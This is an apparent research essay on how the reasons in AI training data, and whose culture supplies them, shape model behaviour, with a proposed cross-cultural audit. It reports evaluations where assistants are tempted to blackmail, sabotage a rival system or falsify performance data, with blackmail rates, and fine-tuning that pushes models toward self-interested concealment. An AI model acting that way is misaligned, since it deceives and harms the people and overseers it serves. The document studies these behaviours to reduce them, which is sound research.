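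Two of the transcripts show the difference, although neither assistant cheats. In the one written without extra instructions, an assistant that inspects ships learns that staff want it to sabotage a rival system. It mostly sets out the facts and what they mean for its goals. In the one written with extra instructions, an assistant that protects donor materials could falsify performance data. It lists its obligations, including being open about the situation and objecting to an unfair measure through proper channels.

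The extra instructions came in several versions, which were about deferring to humans, transparency, social norms, honesty, uncertainty or how to respond to unjust rules. The best version combined several of these. Kutasov and colleagues therefore came close to varying the reasons while holding the behavior fixed. But they compared only how often the resulting models misbehaved, and all these values count against blackmail, so the comparison could not show whether a model trained on deference differs from one trained on honesty when the two values conflict. An auditor with access to both models could test this by asking each to tell the parents a comforting lie on the daughter's instructions, since deference favors telling the lie and honesty favors refusing.

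The most efficient training data were conversations in which the assistant only gives advice. In each one, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around someone's oversight, and the assistant helps them think through the choice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of misbehavior. Since only the user faces a temptation in these conversations, the model must have learned something more general than how to resist a particular kind of temptation.

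To find out which part of the procedure mattered, the researchers left out one step at a time. The full procedure gave a misbehavior rate of about 1 percent. Without the step in which Claude improved the user's question, the rate was 2 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, it was 19 percent. This is a large effect for one round of editing, but the reasons may not account for all of it, because the rewriting could also have changed the advice itself, its tone or its length.

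Reasons also had an effect when they came in documents and stories. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and on fiction in which AIs behave well and the narrator describes how they decide. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers. But the trained models still gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. A model can apparently learn a developer's reasons as facts about a character without fully adopting them.

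### Training on reversed norms

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) looked at the rationales themselves. They took rules of thumb about fairness and cheating from a dataset based on Reddit communities where people discuss everyday conflicts, and fine-tuned three small models, LLaMA, Qwen and Pixtral, on about 2,900 of these examples. They fine-tuned a second copy of each model on reversed examples, for which another AI model had written an opposing rule and action.

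The models then responded to 100 dilemmas. In half of them, which are similar to the family example, a personal assistant discovers something that its user is hiding from a partner, such as a debt or an addiction, and has to conceal or reveal it. In the other half, an assistant in an institution such as a personnel department learns that favoritism decided an appointment.

Two of the researchers sorted 180 of the rationales, 20 from each of nine conditions, without knowing which version of the model had produced them. Before fine-tuning, 40 percent of LLaMA's rationales cited rules or professional boundaries, and another 40 percent cited moral principles such as honesty. After training on the reversed norms, 85 percent (17 of 20) cited self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. The shift is too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain with only 20 rationales per condition.

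The same data affected the other models less. About 65 percent of Pixtral's rationales became self-interested, though its answers were often incoherent. About 70 percent of Qwen's rationales still cited moral principles. An auditor therefore can't assume that the same reasons will change different models to the same degree.

A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation, could override the training. When the prompt called for honesty and fairness, all of LLaMA's sampled rationales cited moral principles, even after training on the reversed norms. With a prompt that called for the opposite, 85 percent of the original LLaMA's rationales were self-interested. Companies that build products on a model usually write their own system prompts, so an auditor who tests the model only without one could miss the reasons users get.

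This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the reversed examples recommended different actions as well as different rules. The models may have learned to act selfishly and then given reasons to match. The reversed scenarios were also 2.3 times as long as the originals.

After LLaMA was trained on the ordinary norms, about 25 percent of its answers stated a rule that did not match the action it chose, up from about 1 percent before. These figures are rough, because the two AI models that judged the answers agreed only weakly with each other. Still, they suggest that training on rules can make a model's behavior less consistent with the reasons it gives.

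### When reasons help little or do harm

Outside ethics, adding rationales to training data often makes models worse. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model from 2023 on 18 tasks, with and without a rationale before each answer. The rationales improved accuracy by more than 40 percent on all four sets of math problems but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. They helped most on the hardest tasks, where a model benefits from working through steps.

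*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for Chinese-language tasks, such as identifying a writer's stance. A mid-sized model trained only on the correct answers scored 88.5 on average. Adding a rationale after each answer in the training data lowered the score to 84.4. Rationales are much longer than answers, so the model was mostly learning to reproduce the rationales. When the researchers measured errors on answers and rationales separately and gave both enough weight, the score rose to 88.8.

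That method helped more on tasks the models had not trained on. It beat training on answers alone in all 12 comparisons that Shi and colleagues report, by widely varying margins. On a test of Chinese linguistics, the smallest model improved from 26.9 to 41.1, and the mid-sized one only from 52.4 to 53.2. This fits the argument about underdetermined examples, since a reason should matter most in cases the examples don't cover.

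The correct answers in these tasks don't depend on the rationale, which can only help or hinder a model in finding them. A moral reason can also affect which answer is right in the next case, so the results are weak evidence about moral reasons. They still matter for experimental design, because long rationales could outweigh the behavior they are supposed to justify during training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, is more serious contrary evidence. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that chose to behave badly. The documents included the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative. A third copy skipped this stage. The researchers then trained all three on math, coding and other reasoning, without any safety training.

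On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on good behavior first. In conversations less like the documents, the two trained copies did about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents on tasks such as coding, the average differences between the three were not significant. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on *bad* behavior did better. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may have mattered more than what the AIs in the documents chose.

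Anthropic's documents described Claude, and most of its experiments also included some training on good behavior. OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs in general. Either difference could explain why reasons carried over in one company's experiments and faded in the other's, but nobody has tested which one does.

Anthropic has since become more cautious about how broadly such training works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which showed only that reasons work better than bare examples. An auditor who finds that a model prefers honesty-based reasons in family conversations therefore can't assume that it has the same preference in medical or workplace ones.

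### From the choice of reasons to culture

The cheese experiment shows that the choice of reasons can change a model's behavior even when it learns the same preferences, and Kutasov and colleagues' results show that training on reasons can affect behavior well outside the training data. Neither study varied the culture the reasons came from. A pro-America reason is about a country, but someone from any culture could write it. Nguyen and colleagues did use norms from particular communities, but they compared those norms with their opposites rather than with another community's norms.

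Cultural differences are closely relevant to a common kind of training, in which a program called a reward model scores a model's answers. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward models can pick the right answer for the wrong reasons. In one example, two reward models correctly chose the better of two sets of short advertisements. One model rejected the worse set because it exceeded the length limit and left out the product's name. The other model preferred the better set for its emojis and neat labels.

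To address this, the researchers rewarded a model only when it reached the right verdict for reasons that matched those of human annotators. This improved its accuracy on two benchmarks by 3 and 7 percentage points, compared with rewarding the verdict alone. The human reasons in the example are facts that anyone can check, such as a character count. But if developers used the same method on moral questions, they would directly reward the model for agreeing with the annotators about which reasons count. The model might then score an answer lower for offering a good reason that people in another country would give.

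The effect of culture could still be much smaller than the effect in the cheese experiment. Different countries' reasons overlap heavily, as the research on morality showed. Suppose American writers cited honesty to justify 60 percent of a set of refusals and family roles to justify the other 40 percent, and Indian writers did the reverse. Models trained on either set would learn that both reasons matter. The two models might reproduce this fairly large difference of 20 percentage points in their rationales and yet behave the same way in nearly every new case.

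### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would keep the behavior fixed and change only where the reasons come from. India and the United States are a good first pair because they differ clearly in moral judgment. Researchers would start with about 3,000 requests and one response to each. They would ask readers in both countries whether each response is right, then drop any response that many readers in either country reject, because people write strained reasons for behavior they dislike.

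Next, a few hundred people in each country write reasons for the remaining responses, without help from an AI model, which might change their reasons. If the Indian writers use Hindi, translators put their reasons into English, and the researchers should have the American reasons translated into Hindi and back so that translation affects both sets. The researchers also match the two sets for length and don't change the wording of the responses.

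Then they randomly divide each country's writers into two halves and train five copies of the same model on the same requests and responses:

- one without reasons
- two with American reasons, one for each half of the writers
- two with Indian reasons, one for each half of the writers

Dividing each country's writers into groups shows how much two models differ when their reasons come from different people in the same country. Without that comparison, the researchers could mistake the habits of a few writers for a cultural difference. They should also train each copy several times with different random seeds, because fine-tuning results vary between runs.

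The tests use requests that were not in the training data. Some should resemble the training requests. Others should change a detail so that the reasons lead to different actions, such as making the account the daughter's alone. The rest should come from another setting, such as a hospital. For each request, the researchers separately record what the model does and the reason it gives.

Suppose the two American copies keep the daughter's news private in 70 and 74 percent of the cases where the account is hers alone, and the two Indian copies do so in 55 and 59 percent. The country averages, 72 and 57 percent, differ by 15 points, while copies from the same country differ by 4. If repeated runs gave similar figures, the source of the reasons would clearly have changed the model's behavior. A 5-point difference between countries would mean very little, because copies from the same country differ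 by almost as much.

If only the rationales differ between countries, the model has learned how each group talks about such cases, but its decisions haven't changed. That would still matter to users who find the reasons odd. If the four copies trained on reasons resemble one another but differ from the copy trained without them, then training on reasons has an effect that doesn't depend on which of these two countries the reasons came from.

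A university could afford this experiment, since Nguyen and colleagues trained all their models on part of a single graphics processor, with a similar number of examples. But small models may not respond as large ones do, so a developer would need to repeat the experiment with its own model. It should run the tests twice, once after the fine-tuning and once after the rest of its usual training, because the effects of earlier training lasted at Anthropic but mostly faded at OpenAI.

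## Whose reasons enter the training data

An auditor who can't run that experiment can still find out where a model's reasons came from. She can use this to judge whose common sense the model might favor and which countries to include in her rating study, though it won't prove that the model favors anyone's reasons.

### Tracing a rationale to its source

Developers discard and rewrite much of what annotators produce, so the auditor should start from the finished fine-tuning data and work backward. She draws about 100 rationales at random and answers six questions about each:

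1. Who wrote the principle behind it, such as a line in a model spec or a rating guide?
2. Who chose the situation?
3. Who or what wrote the rationale, and did anyone or anything rewrite it?
4. What instructions and sample answers did the writer have?
5. In which language did the writer work, and did anyone translate the result?
6. Who or what rated or filtered the rationale, and by what rule?

"Unknown" is an acceptable answer, and the auditor should report how often she gave it. If people did the work, she records how many there were and where they live. If a model did it, she asks the same six questions about the data that trained that model, as far back as the records go.

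A sample of 100 rationales shows which sources dominate but can miss small ones. A source that supplied 3 percent of the rationales has about a 5 percent chance of not appearing in the sample (0.97^100).

An outside auditor usually has to reconstruct the answers from published papers, which may leave out what she needs. For example, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, used a well-known dataset and had to ask its creators about the annotators' backgrounds, which the public version omits.

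### Social Chemistry and Delphi

The *Social Chemistry 101* dataset (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 rules of thumb about everyday behavior, for example that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the rules. Each rule judges an action, and some also give a reason. Researchers still train models on these rules, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

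The workers wrote their rules in response to 104,000 short situations. About 60 percent of these were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The rest were sentences from a collection of everyday stories and headlines from the American advice column *Dear Abby*. Family quarrels that people would take to an aunt or a priest rather than to strangers online were unlikely to appear.

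Of the 137 workers, 89 percent were white and 94 percent had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues stated that they set out to describe English-speaking cultures in North America and left other countries to later research.

The workers' instructions also limited which reasons could appear. Workers had to explain good and bad behavior as if to a five-year-old, and each rule had to make sense to someone who had not read the situation. In one sample situation, someone is angry at their sister, who missed their father's funeral because of his criminal past. Under the guidelines, workers could not answer that this father had hurt his daughter and that nobody should judge her too harshly, but they could give the rule that families may cut off contact with someone who commits serious crimes. A worker who thought the answer depended on what had happened between the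 father and daughter had no acceptable way to say so. The same instructions would have restricted writers in Seoul or Delhi in this way.

The researchers then checked the workers' rules by hand and sent feedback, and only people who passed a quiz and a trial period could join the main group. This probably improved the rules, but it also taught the workers what the researchers considered a good rule.

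Workers also estimated what share of people would agree with each rule, although the question did not say which people. For most rules, only one worker answered. Galarnyk and colleagues found that when 50 workers labeled the same rule, the workers' estimates agreed no better than chance. Anyone who keeps only the rules with high estimated agreement, as Nguyen and colleagues did, is therefore relying, for most rules, on one American's guess about what other people think.

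Social Chemistry became the main source for Delphi, a model that judges short descriptions of actions. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), lists four source datasets. Social Chemistry supplied about 1.5 million judgments, or 89 percent. Moral Stories, a dataset of short narratives, supplied another 144,000. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, points out that Moral Stories itself drew on Social Chemistry. Together the two datasets make up about 97 percent of the collection, so an auditor who only counted datasets would miss that nearly all the judgments go back to the same set of rules.

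Jiang and colleagues argue that learning from many people's judgments lets researchers rely less on their own moral views. This is true of individual verdicts, since no researcher had to decide whether running a blender at dawn is rude. But researchers still chose the forums, the workers and the instructions, and Jiang and colleagues accept that some such choices were unavoidable. In 2021, they wrote that Delphi predicted "people's ethical judgments", and in 2025 they wrote, more precisely, that it predicted those of "US participants".

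Recruiting in the United States remained common. The workers who described social expectations for *NormBank* (2023) all spoke English and lived there, and they needed an approval rate of at least 98 percent on earlier work. The approval requirement screens out careless workers, but it may also screen out people whose answers surprised earlier clients.

### Preference data

Developers of chat models also collect preference data. An annotator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict such choices. Annotators' views on what counts as a good reason can enter the training data this way even if they never write one down. If two refusals differ only in their justification, each choice between them teaches the reward model which justification to score higher. The auditor therefore needs the guide that annotators followed and a list of who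 they were.

A course for survey researchers by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) lists four groups that label training data: crowdworkers, experts such as doctors and lawyers, researchers and their students, and language models. Developers often hire crowdworkers through companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Prolific, so a contractor may own the records the auditor wants.

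Knowing that the annotators were American isn't enough to tell whose judgments the data reflects. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 45,000 annotations from a sample of 1,484 people that matched the US population in sex, age and race. They found that people's backgrounds affected how they labeled the same material, including how offensive or polite they judged it to be.

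To test which Americans 2024 models resembled, Galarnyk and colleagues asked 11 models how many people would agree with each of 400 Social Chemistry rules, and compared the answers with those of 100 workers. Nine models came closest to workers under 30, and the other two to workers in their thirties. The result for income is less clear. Eight models came closest to workers earning $75,000 to $100,000, and three to those earning less than $30,000. The higher income group had only 15 workers, so its typical answer to a rule depended on very few people.

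Researchers have since recruited much wider pools of people. By May 2023, 1,096 people in 87 countries had supplied 16,299 judgments about social acceptability and hate speech, letting researchers see whose views existing datasets and models matched. For the D3CODE dataset, more than 4,000 people in 21 countries rated how offensive they found about 4,500 sentences. PRISM, published in 2024, records 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, along with the people's ratings of the answers. PRISM averages only 20 people per country, which is too few to compare most countries.

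The Community Alignment dataset, from 2025, is the most useful of these for tracing reasons. It contains almost 200,000 comparisons of AI answers, made by people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States, some of whom explained their choices in writing. Before using these explanations, an auditor has to separate those that justify what the assistant did from those that only explain why someone chose an answer, such as "It was shorter."

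In 2025, OpenAI also consulted the public on its Model Spec. It had more than 1,000 people around the world judge answers to debatable requests, compared their views with the document, and changed some of it. OpenAI decided which suggestions to adopt, so the auditor's record for a revised passage should name both the public and the company. The auditor also needs evidence that a developer used a wide dataset, because publishing a dataset doesn't show that any particular model learned from it.

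### One winner from a mixed pool

A wide pool can still produce narrow training data if the developer keeps only the most popular reason. Suppose that two groups of annotators rate two justifications for the refusal in the family example on a seven-point scale. These numbers are invented:

| | Honesty reason | Role reason |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Group B | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The groups disagree about which reason is better, though both find both reasons fairly good. The developer averages all the ratings and trains the model on the reason with the higher average:

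| Pool | Honesty reason | Role reason | Reason kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 5.53 | 4.85 | Honesty |
| 50% A, 50% B | 5.25 | 5.05 | Honesty |
| 20% A, 80% B | 5.04 | 5.20 | Role |

Raising group B's share of the annotators from a tenth to a half does not change the training data. If *b* is that share, the honesty reason averages 5.6 − 0.7*b* and the role reason averages 4.8 + 0.5*b*, so the role reason averages higher only if group B makes up more than two thirds of the annotators.

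Group A has this advantage because its members rate the honesty reason 0.8 points above the role reason, while group B's members prefer the role reason by only 0.4 points. In effect, each member of group A counts twice as much as a member of group B. That might be fair if group A really cares more. But group B's members may just avoid the ends of the scale, in which case a difference in response style determines what the model learns.

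Counting each annotator's favorite reason would solve the problem with the scale, but the training data would still leave out the losing reason, even if 49 percent of annotators preferred it.

Real selection is usually less extreme, because the preferred reason varies by request and some datasets keep several answers to each. If the developer has kept the discarded rationales, the auditor can measure the loss by classifying samples from before and after selection and comparing how often each kind of reason appears. If 45 percent of the rationales appealed to roles before selection and 10 percent afterward, recruiting more annotators from group B would probably help little.

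### A few authors and an earlier model

In some current training data, a model writes the reasons instead of human annotators. At Anthropic, Claude writes the rationales using principles from the company's constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names two lead authors and three other people, and credits "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on Claude's character and tries to make the rest of Claude's training consistent with it. The document explains most of its rules so that Claude can understand the reasoning and ideally agree with it.

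For their advice conversations, Kutasov and colleagues divided that document into small sections and generated a difficult situation for each, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote and revised the conversations. The researchers had a language model remove any transcripts about temptation in which the assistant gave in. They also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model they used for reinforcement learning, but this worked less well. They think the preference model was poor at recognizing good behavior in such situations.

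For one of these rationales, the auditor would record that a few people at an American company wrote the principle in English and that a model wrote the justification. Annotators still influenced the justification indirectly, because Claude Sonnet 4 had learned from human writing and human feedback. The influence is also partly circular, since Claude models contributed to the constitution that other Claude models learn from.

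This arrangement has advantages over a crowd. Anyone can read the constitution and object to a particular line, which isn't possible with the unstated assumptions of 137 workers. A language model has also learned from text by people in far more places than those workers came from, and a developer can tell it to consider other traditions.

If one model writes all the rationales, its habits affect all of them. Suppose one of the 137 Social Chemistry workers appealed to honesty whenever she could. If all the workers wrote the same number of rules, her habit would affect less than 1 percent of them. A model with the same habit could bring honesty into every rationale it writes. A little evidence suggests that models vary less than people do. The 11 models that Galarnyk and colleagues tested agreed with each other slightly more than the human workers did, though they still didn't agree much.

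A model also has to interpret the principles it works from. For example, under its constitution, Claude should respect a user's right to decide "things within their own life and purview". Many readers in Chicago would say that an adult daughter's job is within her own purview, while some parents in Punjab would say that it concerns the whole family. Both groups could accept the principle as written. A model that revises thousands of answers to fit the principle has to choose an interpretation, and may choose the same one every time. So the auditor should read the rationales as well as the constitution, and ask whether anyone from outside the developer's culture reviewed those rationales.

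Stories raise the same issue. Kutasov and colleagues used about 12,000 model-written stories whose characters show good mental health, for instance by setting healthy boundaries and managing self-criticism. The family in the example more or less disagrees about what counts as a healthy boundary between a grown woman and her parents. The stories were meant to improve an AI's character in general, and nothing suggests they taught Claude to side with daughters, but a cultural auditor would want to read the ones about families.

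Nguyen and colleagues compared the language of their training data with the rationales of the fine-tuned models, and found that models trained on reversed norms used phrases such as "setting boundaries" to justify keeping secrets. When training records are missing, an auditor could check whether such phrases became more common in a model's rationales after fine-tuning.

### What French readers accepted

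Reasons from a narrow group can still be acceptable to people elsewhere. *HISTOIRESMORALES* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025) translated the 12,000 narratives of Moral Stories into French. Four French annotators reviewed 500 of the norms and their accompanying actions. They accepted 98 percent of the norms as suited to France. They also largely agreed with the original moral labels, clearly disagreeing on only 1 percent of the moral actions and 4 percent of the immoral ones.

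In one story, a young man out with friends sees a call from his parents. The norm is that ignoring a parent's calls is hurtful, which people in both countries accept. An auditor who assumed that every norm written by an American worker expresses a distinctly American view would have been wrong about nearly all the norms the French annotators saw.

The figure is weaker evidence about justifications. A norm counted as accepted if no more than one of the four annotators objected. The people who worked on the dataset were students, 80 percent of them in computer science. France is also culturally closer to the United States than most countries are, and the translation model was instructed to adapt the stories to France, so that a one-dollar tip became a one-euro tip. Most importantly, the annotators judged only whether each norm suited France, so they could accept all 500 and still think other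 reasons were better.

A review of existing norms also can't reveal which ones are missing. Leteno and colleagues point out that the dataset omits some matters on which France and the United States differ sharply, such as carrying weapons. French writers starting from French situations might have produced many norms that no American worker thought of.

The same paper shows why an auditor should check the original records. It describes the people behind the English stories as coming from different countries, but 98.5 percent of them were in the United States, according to the demographics that Jiang and colleagues reproduce from the original dataset.

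Some multilingual datasets have very few annotators, which limits their use as a source of missing reasons. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 Twitter posts in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. Native speakers labeled the moral concerns in each post and highlighted the words that led them to each label. Two people did this for Portuguese, and one for each of the other languages.

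Posts labeled as appealing to authority contain about 15 percent of the words in the Persian part of the dataset, but only 1 percent of those in the Italian part. This difference could come from the two annotators or from the posts, since many of the Italian ones were about politics and immigration, so it isn't enough to conclude that Iranians care more about authority than Italians do. Even the two Portuguese annotators, who discussed their disagreements, only partly agreed on which words to highlight, with an average overlap of 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match.

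The Persian labels come from one annotator, so a model trained on them would learn that person's view of what is moral in a post. The auditor should record the number of annotators for each language and treat labels from a single annotator as one person's opinion. To find reasons missing from the data, she has to ask people in each country to write their own reasons before she shows them anyone else's.

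## Running a rating study across cultures

In the first round of a rating study, people in each country give their own reasons for an AI's behavior. In the second round, other people in the same countries rate justifications selected from those reasons and matched so that they all address the same behavior.

A survey of everyday norms shows why it helps to ask about reasons as well as behavior. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) had 25,422 people in 90 societies rate 150 scenarios, which combined 15 behaviors with 10 situations. Participants also said what, if anything, was wrong with each. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *We're getting more tolerant*, people generally agreed that kissing in a job interview is vulgar, that laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate and that reading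 a newspaper at the movies makes no sense. Societies differed more in how much weight they gave to each concern. Reasons for an assistant's behavior may follow the same pattern, but a study that offers only a short list of concerns will miss any reason not on the list.

### Choosing the groups

The auditor should choose countries because she expects them to differ in a particular way, and write down the prediction before collecting any data. *Many Labs 2* shows the risk of not doing so. Klein and colleagues found little difference between Western and other societies, but they had recruited wherever collaborators were available. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, 2024) calculated how far the participants' countries were from the United States in values and beliefs. The average distance was 0.062, less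 than the distance between the United States and Germany (0.069), partly because 39 percent of the participants were in the United States.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also simulated the project and found that, even if a typical effect had vanished completely in the most distant countries, the comparison of Western with other societies would have had only a 28 percent chance of detecting this. Their reanalysis of the data barely changed the original conclusions, so they showed that the test was weak but did not show that the cultures differ.

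India and the United States, the pair suggested for the training experiment, are also a good main comparison here, and Canada could serve as a check. If Canadians differ from Americans as much as Indians do, the auditor should suspect her materials or recruiting before attributing the difference to culture. She should also ask raters where they grew up, since about 16 percent of the participants in *Many Labs 2* were born outside the country where they took part.

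Countries also vary internally. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, asked people from five regions of India about everyday customs, such as the usual gift for new parents. For 132 questions, at least four of the five participants in every region gave the same answer. All five regions shared an answer to only 52 of these questions (39 percent). That figure may exaggerate the differences, because "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers, and five people are too few to represent a region. The study also covered customs rather than reasons. Still, an auditor who recruits only in Delhi should not present her result as representative of India. In each country she should set quotas for region, age and education, since adults in Brazil and Philadelphia differed more by class than by nationality.

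Online raters from different countries may resemble each other more than the populations of those countries do. A graduate in Bangalore who answers surveys for money may have more in common with a graduate in Boston than with a farmer in Bihar. Good data quality doesn't solve this problem. *Western researchers can and should be accessing Eastern samples*, a conference poster by Wang, Gao and colleagues, reports that about 90 percent of both Chinese and American participants passed one kind of attention check. This shows that the Chinese participants read carefully but doesn't show whether they were typical of China.

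Evidence about students needs similar care. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used the 90-society survey, whose participants were mostly students. In 54 of the societies, they compared the students' average ratings with the averages for all participants, and the two correlated at 0.98. But the students' ratings went into both averages, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

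If online raters don't represent their countries, the countries can appear to agree when they don't. To check for this, the auditor can recruit perhaps 50 people offline in each country and add a few questions from a national survey to the study. If the offline raters prefer different reasons from the online raters, or the online raters' answers are far from the national figures, a small difference between the online samples is weak evidence that the countries agree.

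AI models can't yet stand in for the missing raters. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate each society's average ratings. The estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. For the average scenario, they correlated with the real ratings at only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. Newer models may do better, but the auditor would need human ratings to find out.

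### Collecting reasons in several languages

The *UniMoral* dataset, described in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025), gives an idea of what such a study costs and yields. Participants read moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian or Spanish and chose between two actions. For 194 dilemmas in each language, they also explained their choice and rated from 1 to 5 how well it fitted four ethical principles and how much factors such as emotions, laws and relationships had influenced it. Three people answered each dilemma, which gave 582 full responses per language, or 3,492 in total. Up to 113 people took part in each language and were paid about $13 an hour. Explaining takes time, so each person gave only seven full responses, while people who only chose an action gave thirty.

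Participants in every language gave high ratings to acting with good character. Hindi and Arabic speakers also gave high ratings to respecting rights, Russian speakers to following rules, and Spanish speakers to doing good for the majority. These patterns suggest hypotheses, but the participants were not all defending the same behavior, since their choices split almost equally between the two actions. With three people per dilemma, there are also too few ratings to compare languages on any single dilemma.

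The auditor can hold the behavior constant and keep the free-text explanations. Suppose she has 24 behaviors, including the refusal in the family example, and asks 60 people in each of two countries to write a reason for eight of them. She gets 20 reasons for each behavior from each country (60 × 8 ÷ 24), or 960 in total. If each person takes half an hour, paying them at UniMoral's rate costs $780. Readers from both countries then sort the reasons into kinds, and she selects kinds that are common in both countries and kinds that are common in only one.

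The researcher picks one honesty reason and one role reason by American writers, and one of each by Indian writers. She has each translated into the other language, and raters in both countries see all four. If she used only reasons by American writers, the role reason might become stiff in Hindi while the honesty reason stayed natural, and Indian raters would seem to dislike role reasons because of the translation.

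When writing quality is unequal, raters tend to prefer the local version of the same kind of reason. Suppose Indian raters give an honesty reason written in Hindi 5.5 and one translated from English 4.9 (invented figures). Both reasons appeal to honesty, so the 0.6 difference can't come from a preference for or against it. It probably comes from the translation, or from a detail that the American writer left out. The auditor should trust a difference between honesty and role reasons only if it appears in both the local and the translated versions.

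### Checking the translations

Back-translation is the usual check. One translator puts the English into Hindi, a second translator who has not seen the original puts it back into English, and the auditor compares the two English texts. This catches omissions and plain mistakes but can miss differences that English doesn't express.

Kumar and Jurgens translated the dilemmas in UniMoral by machine and checked them by hand, but the Chinese version of one dilemma still has two errors. In it, a police officer has to decide whether to arrest his cousin. The story calls the cousin 堂兄, an older male cousin who is the son of the father's brother, but the list of options calls him 表兄弟, a word for cousins through the mother or the father's sister. The second option also lacks its main clause, "Withhold the arrest and further investigate", and mentions only the risks. Back-translation would reveal the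 missing clause but not the change of cousin, because both Chinese words would come back as "cousin". That change is a serious error in a study of family duty. The auditor should therefore also have someone read only the Chinese version and describe who is related to whom, what happened and how the sentences sound.

A story can be translated accurately and still be culturally unfamiliar to its readers. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, object that an American story set at Thanksgiving or in a Wendy's restaurant keeps its American context when translated into Korean or Hindi. For their own dataset, an AI model adapted each story to the new culture, and native speakers then corrected it using a checklist. They might, for instance, replace Amazon with the Korean company Naver.

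An auditor can also adapt a scenario too much. If the Indian daughter turns down a government post and the American daughter turns down a job in a shop, the secret is more serious in one country than in the other, and the auditor may mistake this for a difference in values. The auditor can change names, places and forms of address, but should keep who shares the account, what the daughter did and what she asked. The auditor should also ask raters how serious they think the secret is.

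Even competent translators make different choices. Wang, Gao and colleagues gave Chinese participants the same materials in five translations, and the answers differed noticeably. But one well-known effect appeared in all five. People judge a side effect of a company chairman's decision to be more intentional when it harms the environment than when it helps. The auditor can run a smaller version of this test by ordering two independent translations of each reason and showing each to a random half of the raters. If the countries' ratings differ with only one of the translations, the wording is probably responsible.

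### Wording the question

Ratings of how "sensible", "convincing" or "morally right" a reason is measure different things. A reader may find it sensible for the assistant to mention its role in the family but still not be convinced that the refusal was right, while a reader who already agreed with the refusal didn't need convincing. Asking what is "morally right" can lead people to judge the refusal instead of the reason, and in Buchtel and colleagues' research, Chinese and Western students applied "immoral" to different behaviors. A plainer question is "How good a reason is this for what the assistant did?", rated from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good).

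Moral words in the reasons themselves can cause the same trouble. A Chinese writer might appeal to 孝 (*xiào*), which English dictionaries translate with the stiff phrase "filial piety". The auditor can test such a word by adding a version of the reason that uses a paraphrase, such as "what children owe their parents". If the two versions get similar ratings in China but very different ones in the United States, American raters are reacting to the word more than to the idea.

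Raters should judge the refusal before they see any justification. Rationales written by language models can sway people's judgments of what is plausible, according to *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), and a good reason might make the refusal itself look better. For each behavior, a rater therefore does the following:

1. reads the story and answers two questions about the facts
2. rates whether the assistant acted rightly
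3. rates each reason separately, in random order, for how good it is and whether an AI could really have it
4. picks the best reason
5. says whether she accepts each reason, and whether most people where she lives would
6. explains one of her ratings in her own words

The auditor runs the main analysis twice, once with all the ratings and once with only those from people who approved of the behavior. If the difference between countries appears only in the full set, it may reflect disagreement about the behavior rather than about the justification. The smaller set is noisier, so she should compare the sizes of the two differences as well as their statistical significance.

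### Calculating the difference

With the invented ratings from the earlier selection example, the culture-by-reason interaction is group A's gap between the honesty and role reasons minus group B's:

(5.6 − 4.8) − (4.9 − 5.3) = 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2 points.

It would still be 1.2 if group B rated everything a point lower.

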